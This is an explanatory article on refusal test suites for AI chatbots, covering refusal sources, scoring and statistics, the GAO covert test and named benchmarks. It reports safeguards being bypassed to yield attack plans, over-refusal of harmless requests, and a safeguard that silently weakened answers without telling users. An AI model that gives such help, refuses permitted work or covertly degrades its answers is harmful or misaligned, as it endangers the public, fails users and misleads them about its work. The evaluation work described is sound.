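# Test suites for tracking how AI models refuse harmful requests over time

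## What a refusal test suite measures

Companies that offer AI chatbots train and configure them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or building a weapon. A refusal test suite is a fixed, organised set of such harmful requests, usually with harmless ones for comparison. Researchers give the set to a language model (the kind of AI system behind a chatbot) repeatedly to find out whether it refuses more or less often than before. A refusal is any response that gives no substantive help with the request, whether or not the model openly declines. Compliance is a response that gives substantive help, even if it includes many warnings.

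A structured test suite fixes in advance which harms it covers, in what proportions, and how it scores responses. Later runs therefore repeat the same measurement, and the results can represent more than a handful of examples. A few hand-picked prompts show only how a model handled those prompts when they were tried.

### Where a refusal comes from

When a chatbot answers a harmful request with "I can't help with that," the user usually cannot tell which part of the system produced the refusal.

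A refusal may come from the model itself. A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous quantity of writing, which does little to make it refuse requests. Developers then train it further, a step they call alignment. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) divides this step into instruction tuning, which teaches the model to follow instructions, and preference optimisation, which steers it towards responses that people or other models rate as better. If those ratings favour declining to write a racist tweet, the model acquires a tendency to decline, which may carry over to requests that were not in the training data. Some developers publish how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), for example, presents the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Whether models actually behave as intended has to be tested,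 and refusal suites test one part of that behaviour.

A refusal may come from the model itself or from a safety classifier, a separate AI system that inspects requests or responses and can block them. In June 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. When a classifier was triggered, an older, less capable model answered instead, and the user got a notice. Anthropic offered the same underlying model to a small group of approved organisations as Claude Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted. The same model can therefore have quite different refusal rates in different products. OpenAI also combines trained refusals with system-level classifiers and after-the-fact detection of misuse.

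Finally, a model's refusals can depend on its system prompt, a block of standing instructions it receives from whoever runs the service before the user writes anything. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reproduces the core prompt for the company's website and phone apps. Its long passage on refusals includes an instruction not to write malicious code, even for an educational purpose. Developers who use the programming interface supply different instructions or none. Testers therefore have to record the access path, meaning the route by which they reached the model and any filters on it.

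All of this can change while the product's name stays the same. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules behind Fable 5's biology classifier and retrained it without renaming the product. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the system then diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model in the company's tests. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, keeps a dated archive of the system prompts Anthropic publishes. It contains two revisions for Claude Opus 4 and one for Claude Haiku 4.5 that came with no new version number. It also shows that Anthropic added a substantial rule against reproducing song lyrics between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. A suite with a copyright category, run through the app, could record a jump in refusals in that category even if training had changed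 nothing relevant.

Sometimes a model and its safeguards change on the same day. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes a September release that combined new models with looser safeguards, so some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. A tester who compared August and September scores could not tell from the scores alone which change caused the difference.

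Other changes are hard for a refusal suite to detect. Fortune (2026) reported that one of Fable 5's original safeguards, aimed at people developing rival frontier models, weakened the model's answers without notifying the user. A deliberately weakened answer looks much like an ordinary bad one. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and later decided to make it visible.

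Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, add two further difficulties. Language models' output is partly random, so the same question can get different answers even when the service hasn't changed. And nobody can query a service as it was last month. They write about political information, but the argument applies equally to refusals, so a tester who wants a record of change has to collect it as it happens.

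### The parts of a suite

The core of a suite is its list of harmful requests, sorted into harm categories such as fraud or self-harm. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse* (2026) uses a fairly typical layout, with thirty requests on each of ten sensitive topics, graded over five levels from clearly safe educational questions to clearly harmful demands. SORRY-Bench divides requests more finely, into 44 categories. Categories are useful because a model can become laxer about fraud and stricter about self-harm in the same month, which may leave its overall refusal rate unchanged.

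Many suites also contain rewording sets, which are groups of prompts that make the same request in different words. The 300 requests just described each have two paraphrases, for a total of 900 prompts per model. Without rewordings, a tester cannot tell whether a model refuses to help with a given fraud or refuses only one particular wording of the request.

Harmless counterparts are requests that resemble the harmful ones in topic or wording but that a service should answer. Positive controls are requests that any properly working safeguard should refuse, and the tester includes them to check the test itself. If the controls are recorded as answered, the tester should check for a connection to the wrong model or a scoring fault before concluding that the safeguards have failed.

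A judge, which may be a person, a simple rule or another AI model, then labels each response according to a written definition. These definitions differ. Xie and colleagues count a response as compliance only if it contains substantial content that directly assists with the request. Everything else is a refusal, including a cheerful "Sure, here is my response" with nothing useful after it. *Who Pays More for Safety* (2026) classifies any direct attempt at an answer as a "direct answer", however inaccurate or irrelevant. It also divides refusals into direct ones, in which the model simply declines, and indirect ones, in which it offers an alternative instead of an answer, with or without first stating that it cannot answer the original question. The cheerful but empty response is a refusal under the first scheme but would probably be an answer under the second. Changing the judge between two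 runs can therefore change the refusal rate even if the model's responses stay the same.

The tester must also keep the settings fixed. The best known is temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, set it to zero for the models they ran on their own hardware so that others could reproduce the responses. Consumer apps generally don't let the tester set the temperature, so the tester can only repeat each request and average the results. The tester should also record the model version, system prompt, language and account type.

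The last component is the schedule of waves. A wave is one complete run of the suite on one date, and waves may occur daily, weekly or whenever a developer releases a new model.

### One request, followed to a number

Suppose a suite's fraud category contains a request for a phishing email that poses as a bank to get the reader's password. Its harmless counterpart is a request for an email in which a real bank teaches customers to recognise such messages. The two requests share a topic and much of their vocabulary but have opposite purposes. The tester sends each one through the API in a fresh conversation, at temperature zero and with no system prompt.

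If a model asked for a phishing email says that phishing is illegal and then writes the whole email, the judge ignores the warning and labels the response as compliance. If the model gives only some of the help, the label is partial compliance, and the suite needs a rule, set beforehand, for how to count it. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse* uses four labels (full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance, full compliance). For its yes-or-no analysis, it counts partial refusal as refusal and partial compliance as compliance.

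A filter can make refusals harder to measure. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for developers, the interface returns a refusal by Fable 5 as a successful response with a special marker and the name of the classifier responsible. A script that searches the text for apologies could miss these refusals. If the tester has turned on automatic fallback, the judge may label a different model's answer.

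In the invented case no filter fires, and the harmless counterpart gets a full and useful answer. The tester now puts the other 399 harmful requests to the model, one phrasing each, and the judge labels 380 of the 400 responses as refusals. The phishing email is among the twenty that are not. The refusal rate is the share of responses to a stated set of requests that the judge scores as refusals:

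$$\hat{p} = \frac{\text{refusals}}{\text{responses}} = \frac{380}{400} = 95\%$$

That figure is an estimate, because the 400 requests are a sample of the far larger number of similar requests the suite could have included, and a different 400 would have given a slightly different share. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, using a method that should capture the true rate in about 95 of every 100 repetitions. The formula most people learn, $\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$, is unreliable near 0% and 100%, where refusal rates for plainly harmful requests often lie. For 19 refusals in 20 requests, it gives a range of 85% to 105%.

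NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US standards agency, sets out a better method, which Edwin Wilson introduced in 1927 and which works for virtually any sample size and any rate:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of responses and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The observed refusal rate is 95% for both 19 refusals in 20 responses and 380 in 400. For 19 in 20, the numerator is 1.046 ± 0.135 and the denominator is 1.192, so the interval runs from about 76% to 99%. For 380 in 400, the numerator is 0.955 ± 0.022 and the denominator is 1.010, so the interval runs from about 92% to 97%.

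The difference matters most when somebody wants to detect a change. Let the refusal rate fall by ten points in the next wave:

| Number of requests | First wave | Interval | Second wave | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 refusals (95%) | 76% to 99% | 17 refusals (85%) | 64% to 95% |
| 400 | 380 refusals (95%) | 92% to 97% | 340 refusals (85%) | 81% to 88% |

With 20 requests, the drop is two responses and the intervals mostly overlap, but the intervals are clearly separated with 400 requests.

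The calculation assumes that responses are independent, but responses to rewordings of the same request are not. If a suite has 20 requests in 20 phrasings each, and all phrasings of a request always get the same treatment, the 400 responses contain no more information than 20 would. The interval for a 95% rate should then be as wide as it would be for 20 responses. *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* addresses the same problem in surveys by replacing $n$ in Wilson's method with an effective sample size. No similar adjustment corrects for a judge that mislabels responses or a list of requests that misses important harms. Adding more requests of the same kind narrows the interval without reducing those errors.

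### Three questions behind one percentage

A refusal rate on harmful requests measures how often the model declines them. Readers also tend to use it to judge how often the model gives harmful help and how often it refuses harmless requests, which are separate questions.

A model can answer a harmful request without producing anything harmful, for instance by responding to a prejudiced question with an argument against the prejudice, so its refusal rate alone doesn't show how often it gives harmful help. Al Hasan and Biswas label such responses "safe compliance" and define the harmful compliance rate as the probability of unsafe content in response to a toxic prompt. Suppose one model refuses 70 of 100 harmful requests, answers 25 safely and gives harmful help with 5, while a second refuses 90 and gives harmful help with 10. The second model has the higher refusal rate but gives harmful help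 twice as often.

Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests, so a test suite can detect it only by including such requests. A model that refused every message would score 100% on a list of harmful requests. Suites need to measure over-refusal and harmful compliance separately, since Al Hasan and Biswas found the two to be nearly unrelated across 21 models. Developers have begun to report them separately too. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra lists the safe handling of unsafe requests and the avoidance of unnecessary refusals as separate improvements.

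Anthropic's August change to its biology classifier shows how much a suite of only harmful requests can miss. The company says it checked that the retrained classifier still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research content, and that the change benefited people with everyday questions about symptoms or lab results. If that is right, a suite of only harmful biology requests, run in July and again in late August, would have recorded almost no change.

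## Hand-picked prompts and one-off tests

The quickest way to find out what a chatbot refuses is to think of a few requests and try them. Auditors, journalists and ordinary users have found serious failures this way. People also cite such tests as evidence that a service has become stricter or laxer, but that claim is much harder to support.

### The GAO's covert test

In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, covertly tested whether popular chatbots would help plan a terrorist attack. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026; GAO-27-108814), which became public on 18 November, covers ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most-used platforms as of April. After talking to experts, GAO chose two scenarios, a mass-casualty bombing and an attack on the electrical grid, and randomly assigned each platform to one. Investigators tested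 each platform once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

All four platforms produced information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack, each in under 12 hours. In every test, the platforms' safeguards denied requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but GAO got past them. It then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander. The plans had flaws, including misplaced roads in one case and, in another, high walls that would have made the targets hard to see (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*).

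These results are hard to turn into a refusal rate. Each chatbot refused at first, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026), which relays reporting by the broadcaster MS NOW. Scoring only the first responses gives four refusals out of four (Wilson interval 51% to 100%), while scoring the final outcomes gives none (0% to 49%). One platform supplied the information and then locked GAO's account, which neither score captures.

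The test also can't rank the companies. Each platform faced only one scenario, and GAO replaced the platforms' names with letters in its results.

Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system, but said it could not verify GAO's findings. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, noted that GAO had used a paid US account, a type it considers lower-risk and moderates differently. The companies also objected that GAO had no control group to show whether a search engine would have turned up the same material.

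That last complaint somewhat weakens GAO's claim about danger. GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new and says the risk is that the platforms combined it into a plan within hours rather than weeks or months. To measure the time saved, GAO would have needed people to attempt the same task with only a search engine. But the complaint doesn't weaken the finding about refusals, that all four services gave help their safeguards were supposed to withhold.

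The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) has long used covert tests, which its *Investigative Operations* (2007) describes as a way to identify vulnerabilities and failures of internal control. GAO expects more of agencies that run such tests routinely. When it reviewed the Transportation Security Administration's covert tests at US airports, it told the agency to document how it chose scenarios and to examine what might make the tests inconsistent, according to the security news site HSToday.

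### Complaints about Gemini

Users of Google's Gemini app have complained of over-refusal. The fullest account is *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), from The AI Downside, a site that names no authors and relies heavily on forum posts. The article traces the problem to an app version released around 26 August 2026, whose release notes mentioned no change to the filters. Users said the app was blocking ordinary fiction, and one reported that it had treated a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format, as a security risk. The app's Play Store rating reportedly fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars.

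If these users are describing their experiences accurately, Gemini refused some harmless requests, but their posts don't show how often. Yildirim (2026) reported in *Google Gemini Just Hit One Billion Monthly Users in Record Speed* that the app had just reached one billion monthly users. If one user in 100,000 complained about a mistaken refusal each month, there would be 10,000 complaints a month. That number could double without any change to the app if a popular thread encouraged more people to post.

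The timing is weak evidence too. Complaints about Gemini were already mounting on 6 August, when *Is Google deliberately 'dumbing down' Gemini?* (Shapiro, 2026) listed endless text loops, lost context and replies in the wrong language. Ratings also fall for many reasons. MWM, an app-analytics company, attributed the backlash against another Gemini update largely to the removal of image-editing features. In a November poll in *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore* (Walker, 2026), over 60% of more than 1,200 voters said Gemini had got worse in recent months. But the poll asked about Gemini in general, and the voters were self-selected.

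The AI Downside also cites one user's series of 26 test cases, in which the filters allegedly blocked harmless prose but let explicit images through. The article, published on 8 September, gives two dates for the series, 9 August and 9 September. The first is before the update and the second is after the article came out, so readers can't use the series to judge what the update did.

A post on Google's developer forum, *Nano Banana Pro in Flow*, is more useful, although it concerns an image tool rather than the Gemini app. The user says the problem began on 15 July 2026 and lists prompts that worked and prompts that failed. The tool made a portrait of a smiling woman on a white background but refused one of a smiling woman holding a notebook. The user had also tried shorter prompts, new projects and a private browser window. Another person could repeat all of this, but the post has no record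 of how the tool handled the same prompts before 15 July.

Even a well-documented refusal may come from a bug rather than a decision to be stricter. In *Omni video editing instantly rejects harmless prompts in Flow and Gemini app*, a user asked for a green colour effect on a video, and the tool rejected the request as harmful. The user suspected a filter bug that others had already reported.

### What a few prompts can prove

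Getting past a safeguard once is enough to disprove the claim that it always works. GAO's tests show that in spring 2026 determined investigators could get help planning an attack from each of the four most-used chatbots. That would still be true if the same chatbots refused 99% of the harmful requests in a test suite.

Unplanned testing also finds failures that nobody thought to put on a list. A person compiling harmless requests would probably not think of a woman with a notebook. Techzine reported that an app for people with post-traumatic stress disorder or a history of abuse became unusable after a change to the Google model behind it, because users were told that their own experiences were too explicit to process. A list of harmless requests written mainly to resemble crimes could easily miss this kind of failure.

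One-off tests can also stay close to real use and go into much more depth than a suite. GAO's investigators spent hours with commercial products and then had specialists examine the output. A suite usually sends the model a single message, and the judge only labels the response. Having a specialist such as a bomb squad commander review 400 responses every week would be impractical.

### Why they can't measure change

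The most obvious problem is the small number of prompts. A ten-point fall in the refusal rate is hard to detect with 20 prompts, and with only four, a single different response moves the rate by 25 points.

Adding prompts helps only if the tester can say what population of requests they represent. GAO picked two scenarios because they were grave, and Gemini users posted about responses that annoyed them. Neither selection represents harmful or harmless requests in general. If another tester writes a different set next month, a change in the refusal rate may come entirely from the new prompts.

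Missing records also make tests hard to repeat. SpaceXAI's objection about the paid account would matter a great deal to anyone repeating the Grok test from a free account or another country. ABC News reports that GAO redacted the model information to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't reproduce the conditions. Sometimes the tester doesn't have the information either. According to Techzine, developers told Google that it had replaced a model version without notice, and one said the change had made existing evaluations unreliable.

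Another problem is that a developer may fix only the prompt that made the news. Suppose a service consistently complies with 100 of 1,000 harmful requests, a newspaper prints one of the 100, and the developer blocks it. The printed prompt now gets a refusal, but the refusal rate across all 1,000 has risen only from 90% to 90.1%. GAO kept its prompts out of the public report, but it shared findings with the companies on request, and all four say they have since improved their safeguards. If GAO repeated the same conversations next year and got only refusals, it would need new scenarios to find out whether the companies had improved their safeguards generally or fixed only those cases.

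### Regression to the mean

Even a tester with plenty of prompts and perfect records can produce a large false change by rerunning only the prompts that worked.

Suppose a model complies with harmful requests at random 10% of the time. A tester sends it 1,000 prompts, keeps the 100 or so it complies with because they look interesting, and sends those again a month later. The model hasn't changed, so it still has a 10% chance of complying with each prompt, and it refuses about 90 of them. The refusal rate on the saved prompts has gone from 0% to about 90%.

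The reverse happens when a tester keeps the 900 refused prompts, perhaps to check that the safeguards are holding. The model now answers about 90 of them, which makes it look as if the safeguards have weakened.

| Prompts the tester reruns | Refusals in first run | Expected refusals in second run |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 that got help | 0 (0%) | 90 (90%) |
| The 900 that met a refusal | 900 (100%) | 810 (90%) |
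| All 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 900 (90%) |

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When people select cases for an extreme result that was partly luck, the next results tend to be closer to the average. Confidence intervals don't reveal this effect because they assume that nobody chose the prompts by their outcome. For the 100 saved prompts, the Wilson interval is 0% to 4% in the first run and 83% to 94% in the second, which looks like very strong evidence of improvement. A larger collection chosen in the same way would only make the false result look more certain.

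Real prompts don't all have the same chance of success. Let $p$ be a prompt's chance of getting help, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ across the whole set. A prompt gets into the saved collection with probability $p$, and then succeeds again on an unchanged model with probability $p$. The expected share of saved prompts that succeed again is therefore approximately

$$\frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]} = \mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

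If every prompt has a 10% chance of working, the variance is zero and the formula gives 10%, as in the example. If the model always helps with the same 100 prompts and never with the other 900, the variance is 0.09 and the formula gives 100%, so there is no regression. In an intermediate case, 50 prompts always work and the other 950 each have about a 5% chance. The first run still produces about 100 successes, but only about 53 of those prompts work again on a second run. The tester can't tell from a single run which of these situations applies.

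An easy remedy is to send the saved prompts again straight away and use this second result as the baseline. In the original example, the model would refuse about 90 of the 100 that same afternoon and about 90 a month later, so the supposed improvement would disappear. Rerunning all 1,000 prompts also works.

This kind of selection is often unplanned. People post about a refusal because they have just had one, and if the same request works a week later, they may conclude that the company has fixed the filter. In GAO's tests, some requests were denied before others got through. Someone who retried only the requests that got through might well see new refusals even if the model had not changed.

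### The case for picking prompts by hand

Defenders of hand-picking can reply that fixed lists go stale. An earlier GAO report on generative AI noted that evaluation datasets can leak into a model's training data. Products also change, and a list of text requests won't reveal that a new video editor rejects colour effects. Keeping items private and rotating them helps with leaks, but rotation requires new items, and exploratory testing is a good source of them.

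This is a strong argument for doing both kinds of testing, provided the tester keeps discovery separate from measurement. For example, a tester could turn the refused portrait with the notebook into a group of harmless requests by varying the object, setting and wording, then run the whole group from scratch. The original refusal should not count towards the group's first score, because the tester chose it for being a refusal.

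The new items also need their own score at first. Suppose a model refuses 380 of 400 harmful requests, and exploratory testers then add 20 requests that it reliably complies with. It now refuses 380 of 420, so its refusal rate drops from 95% to about 90% even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

Covert tests like GAO's could be made repeatable in a similar way. In each wave, several investigators would test each platform, using new scenarios of comparable difficulty and a fixed time limit. Each would record how long it took to get a usable plan. GAO warns that the time needed can vary with the topic and the user's experience, so one investigator per platform would not be enough.

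## Suites balanced across harm categories

Developers of test suites usually decide what to cover by listing harms and collecting a set number of requests for each. SORRY-Bench, which Xie and colleagues released in 2024 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, is a useful example because they documented how they arrived at both the list and the requests.

### How SORRY-Bench got its categories

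Xie and colleagues began with ten existing datasets of harmful requests, which had incompatible categories. One had a broad category for illegal items, while another separated theft from illegal drug use. Neither covered legal advice or political campaigning, although some of the others did.

The team merged the ten lists and split up the vague entries, replacing "illegal activities", for instance, with fraud, crimes involving animals and other specific offences. One reason is that what counts as illegal varies by country. Hate speech can be a crime in Germany, while the First Amendment often protects it in the United States.

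GPT-4, an OpenAI model, then sorted the requests from the old datasets into the new categories. Four of the researchers read each request that didn't fit and decided whether to add a category or divide an existing one. They repeated the sorting and reviewing until all four agreed that the list needed no more changes. The final list has 44 categories. The first 24 cover hate speech and help with crimes or other legal wrongs, and the last five cover advice that people would normally get from a professional.

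The sorting also showed that the old datasets were unbalanced. Together they had more than three times as many requests about fraud as about self-harm. They also had many requests about hacking, sexual content and social stereotypes, but few about crimes involving animals and violations of personal data. An average over such a pool is misleading, because a drop in a model's refusal rate on self-harm requests would lower its score less than a third as much as the same drop on fraud requests.

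To correct this, Xie and colleagues set a quota of ten requests per category. After removing duplicates and poor-quality items, they still had too few requests in many categories, so they wrote new ones. Only 26 of the final 440 are identical to a request in the older datasets. They phrased all 440 as direct instructions and put other phrasings in a separate set, so that wording alone would not explain a difference between two categories.

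This procedure would miss any harm that none of the ten datasets covered, and the four reviewers, all from one team, may have overlooked the same harms. Xie and colleagues expect the list to need regular revision and note that it has no requests that combine several harms.

The suite's scores for 56 models are now a historical record. Claude 2 and Gemini 1.5 complied with fewer than 10% of the requests, GPT-4o with 30%, and the first version of Mistral 7B, a small model, with 90%. Compliance also varied widely by category. It averaged only 9% to 11% for harassment, child-related crimes and sexual crimes, but most models readily gave legal advice.

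The choice of test can reverse the ranking of two models. Vicuna-13B, an early open model, complied with 32% of the requests in SORRY-Bench, while the second version of Mistral 7B complied with 67%. On SALAD-Bench, another safety test whose results Xie and colleagues compare with their own, Vicuna did worse, with 54% against Mistral's 20%. The two tests also use different judges, so the mix of categories may explain only part of the reversal.

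### Regulations, committees and universal condemnation

SORRY-Bench bases its harm categories on earlier research. *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) instead bases them on eight government regulations from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI companies. It sorts the risks named in these documents into four levels, from four broad groups down to 314 specific categories. Language models drafted requests for each category, and people revised them. The 5,694 prompts include versions in unusual dialects and versions that appeal to an authority.

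The documents listed harms that researchers had overlooked. Zeng and colleagues checked three earlier benchmarks against the 45 categories on the third level of their own taxonomy. SALAD-Bench, the broadest, covered 32, and HarmBench covered 12. None of the three tested automated decision-making, such as having a model decide whether a particular person should get a loan, although regulators in all three jurisdictions treat it as a risk.

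Finer categories also revealed differences that a broad heading would have hidden. The 22 models mostly refused to write hate speech about age, but many would write it about people's genetic information or occupation. They refused requests about suicide or eating disorders more often than requests about cutting.

When a test suite takes its categories from regulations, readers can mistake its refusal rates for legal verdicts. Zeng and colleagues conclude that no model they tested fully aligns with the risk categories in the EU's AI Act, but the Act allows many high-risk uses under certain conditions and doesn't oblige a chatbot to refuse every request connected with them. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark treats the model as the whole system, although a real service may have human oversight or other checks.

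MLCommons, an industry consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, chooses its harm categories by consensus in a working group. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) lists the 12 categories in its AILuminate benchmark: violent crimes, nonviolent crimes, sexual crimes, sexual exploitation of children, weapons that kill indiscriminately, suicide and self-harm, sexual content, hate speech, defamation, privacy violations, intellectual property infringement, and specialised advice on elections, finance, health and law. An earlier draft of the benchmark, described in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark* (2024), had 13 categories but tests for only seven, so its overall results are not comparable with later ones.

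MLCommons' own pages disagree about which version of AILuminate is current. Version 1.1 came out in February 2025 and added French, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* also uses that number, but in June 2026 the main AILuminate page still listed the safety test as v1.0, with 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones per language. The same page included Chinese among the safety test's languages but also described Chinese support as still in development. Anyone quoting an AILuminate result should therefore give its date and language along with the version number.

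Another drawback for tracking is that most of AILuminate's grades are relative. A system gets "Good" if it gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violating responses as a reference system, and "Poor" if it gives more than three times as many. If MLCommons replaced the reference with a safer one, an unchanged chatbot could drop a grade. The percentage of violating responses is a better number to track.

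Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, chose a much narrower range of harms for the Safety Index it launched on 1 December 2026. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) limits the index to harms that are almost universally condemned and have no legitimate use. Its examples include offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The company left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right response is a matter of judgment, and data privacy because it depends so much on context. It plans to add such areas later.

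The index combines four public tests with one that Artificial Analysis wrote, which checks whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques. The company tests proprietary models through their developers' services, but it runs open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on its own machines without safety classifiers. A difference in results between a proprietary and an open-weight model may therefore come from a safety classifier rather than from the models.

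### The dispute over legal advice

Child abuse clearly belongs on a list of harms, but it is less clear that legal advice does. SORRY-Bench and AIR-Bench both count refusing to give legal advice as the safe response, but it would probably not qualify as a harm under the Safety Index's rule about matters of judgment.

The argument for including advice on law, medicine or money is that bad advice can do serious damage, and that some developers have promised to restrict it. Anthropic's usage policy covered advice in regulated industries when Zeng and colleagues tested the Claude 3 models, but the models refused fewer than 20% of such requests. The argument against is that refusals can also hurt people, such as a tenant who can't afford a lawyer and needs a chatbot to explain an eviction notice. In Xie and colleagues' tests, Gemini 1.5 Flash refused all ten requests for legal advice. Whether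 that made it the safest or the least useful model in the category depends on what one thinks chatbots should do.

The disagreement has a large effect on total scores. Advice accounts for five of SORRY-Bench's 44 categories, or 50 requests. A model that complied only with those requests would have a refusal rate of 88.6%, while a model that complied only with the requests in four crime categories would score higher, at 90.9%.

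AILuminate avoids part of the problem by judging the content of an answer. For example, MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* treats a response as unacceptable if it states that a dangerous activity is categorically safe. A careful answer can pass under a rule like that, so the result is a rate of bad answers rather than a refusal rate.

Xie and colleagues answer that users of the suite can ignore the categories they consider permissible. For tracking, there is still good reason to run them, because developers are most likely to change their minds about contested categories. Most earlier versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 refused most requests for advice on adult topics, while GPT-4o answered most of them. That matched OpenAI's Model Spec of May 2024, which permitted such discussion. GPT-4o still refused all ten requests for sexually explicit writing, which the Model Spec ruled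 out. A single "sexual content" category would have obscured this difference.

AIR-Bench has a similar case. OpenAI removed military uses from its list of prohibited uses in January 2024, and Zeng and colleagues found that the two newest versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused under 10% of requests in that category. They interpreted this as the benchmark detecting the policy change. However, the earlier of those versions dates from November 2023, before the policy changed. The low refusal rates and the policy change may reflect the same decision inside OpenAI, but the scores can't establish that.

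A tracking suite should therefore include contested categories and report them separately, without calling a rise in refusals there an improvement. The Safety Index's narrower list makes more sense for helping buyers choose between models, because a ranking needs agreement on whether more or fewer refusals are better.

### What ten requests can show

Suppose a model refuses 400 of SORRY-Bench's 440 requests in one wave, including all ten about self-harm. In the next wave, it complies with those ten, and its other responses don't change.

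| Requests counted | First wave | 95% interval | Second wave | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm (10) | 10 refusals (100%) | 72% to 100% | 0 refusals (0%) | 0% to 28% |
| Whole suite (440) | 400 refusals (90.9%) | 88% to 93% | 390 refusals (88.6%) | 85% to 91% |

A complete collapse in one category's refusal rate moves the overall rate by only 2.3 points, and the two intervals for the whole suite overlap. Someone who looked only at the overall rate would probably attribute the change to chance. The collapse is obvious in the self-harm row, even with only ten requests.

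Ten requests are too few to show much else. If a model refuses nine out of ten, the Wilson interval runs from about 60% to 98%, so the model could comply with a third of such requests or with almost none. A fall from nine refusals to seven would be weak evidence that the model had changed. AIR-Bench's categories are smaller, with five to ten base requests each before rewording. For a model that refuses six out of six, the interval is 61% to 100%.

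Comparing many categories also produces false alarms. If a tester compares two waves of an unchanged model in 44 categories, using a statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate, about two categories will seem to have changed. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 90%. A common correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, leaving about 0.1% per category. At that threshold, a category that started at ten refusals out of ten would have to fall to two before the tester could report a change using Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts.

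One way to measure each category more precisely is to write more requests. Estimating a 90% refusal rate to within five points takes about 140 requests per category, or more than 6,000 for 44 categories. AILuminate has an average of 1,000 private prompts for each of its 12 hazards, but MLCommons still warns of substantial uncertainty from prompt sampling, judge errors and variation in a system's responses to the same prompt.

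Grouping related categories in advance takes less work. The five advice categories together have 50 requests, and 45 refusals out of 50 give an interval of 79% to 96%. The tester can then use single categories to decide what to investigate further. If self-harm refusals drop from nine to six, the tester can write and run 100 new self-harm requests. Regression to the mean will not affect the new requests, because nobody chose them by their results.

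Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) give some reason to doubt that testers need so many categories. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, they analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 models and found that three factors explained most of the differences between models: strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and the handling of harms that depend on context. For several of the benchmarks, about ten questions, chosen one at a time based on the model's earlier answers, were enough to estimate the model's score on the full benchmark.

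That is a strong argument against running eight overlapping benchmarks to rank models, but a weaker one against using them to track one service over time. A developer may retrain a single classifier, which changes refusals in one category without changing the model's general strictness. Ten questions chosen to measure general strictness could easily miss that change.

### Choosing weights and keeping them

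An overall refusal rate is a weighted average of the rates in each category:

$$R = \sum_c w_c\, r_c, \qquad \sum_c w_c = 1$$

Here $r_c$ is the refusal rate in category $c$ and $w_c$ is that category's weight. SORRY-Bench gives each category a weight of 1/44 by including ten requests in each. In a suite that pools whatever requests are available, each category's weight is the share of requests that happen to fall in it.

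A suite's overall score can depend heavily on how it weights harm categories. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the models' average safety score was 95.7% for misinformation but only 24.3% for privacy and impersonation. In a suite with just those two categories, the same responses would give an overall score of 60% with equal weights, 78% with three quarters of the weight on misinformation, and 42% with three quarters on privacy and impersonation.

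Equal weighting is easy to explain and needs no outside data. But it gives crimes involving animals the same weight as crimes involving children. The result also depends on how finely the authors divided each subject, since splitting fraud into three categories roughly triples its weight.

Weighting by severity addresses the first objection, if people can agree on how severe each harm is. But giving a heavy weight to a category with few requests makes the overall rate sensitive to individual responses. If weapons had ten requests and 30% of the weight, changing one response would move the overall rate by three points, compared with about 0.2 under SORRY-Bench's equal weights.

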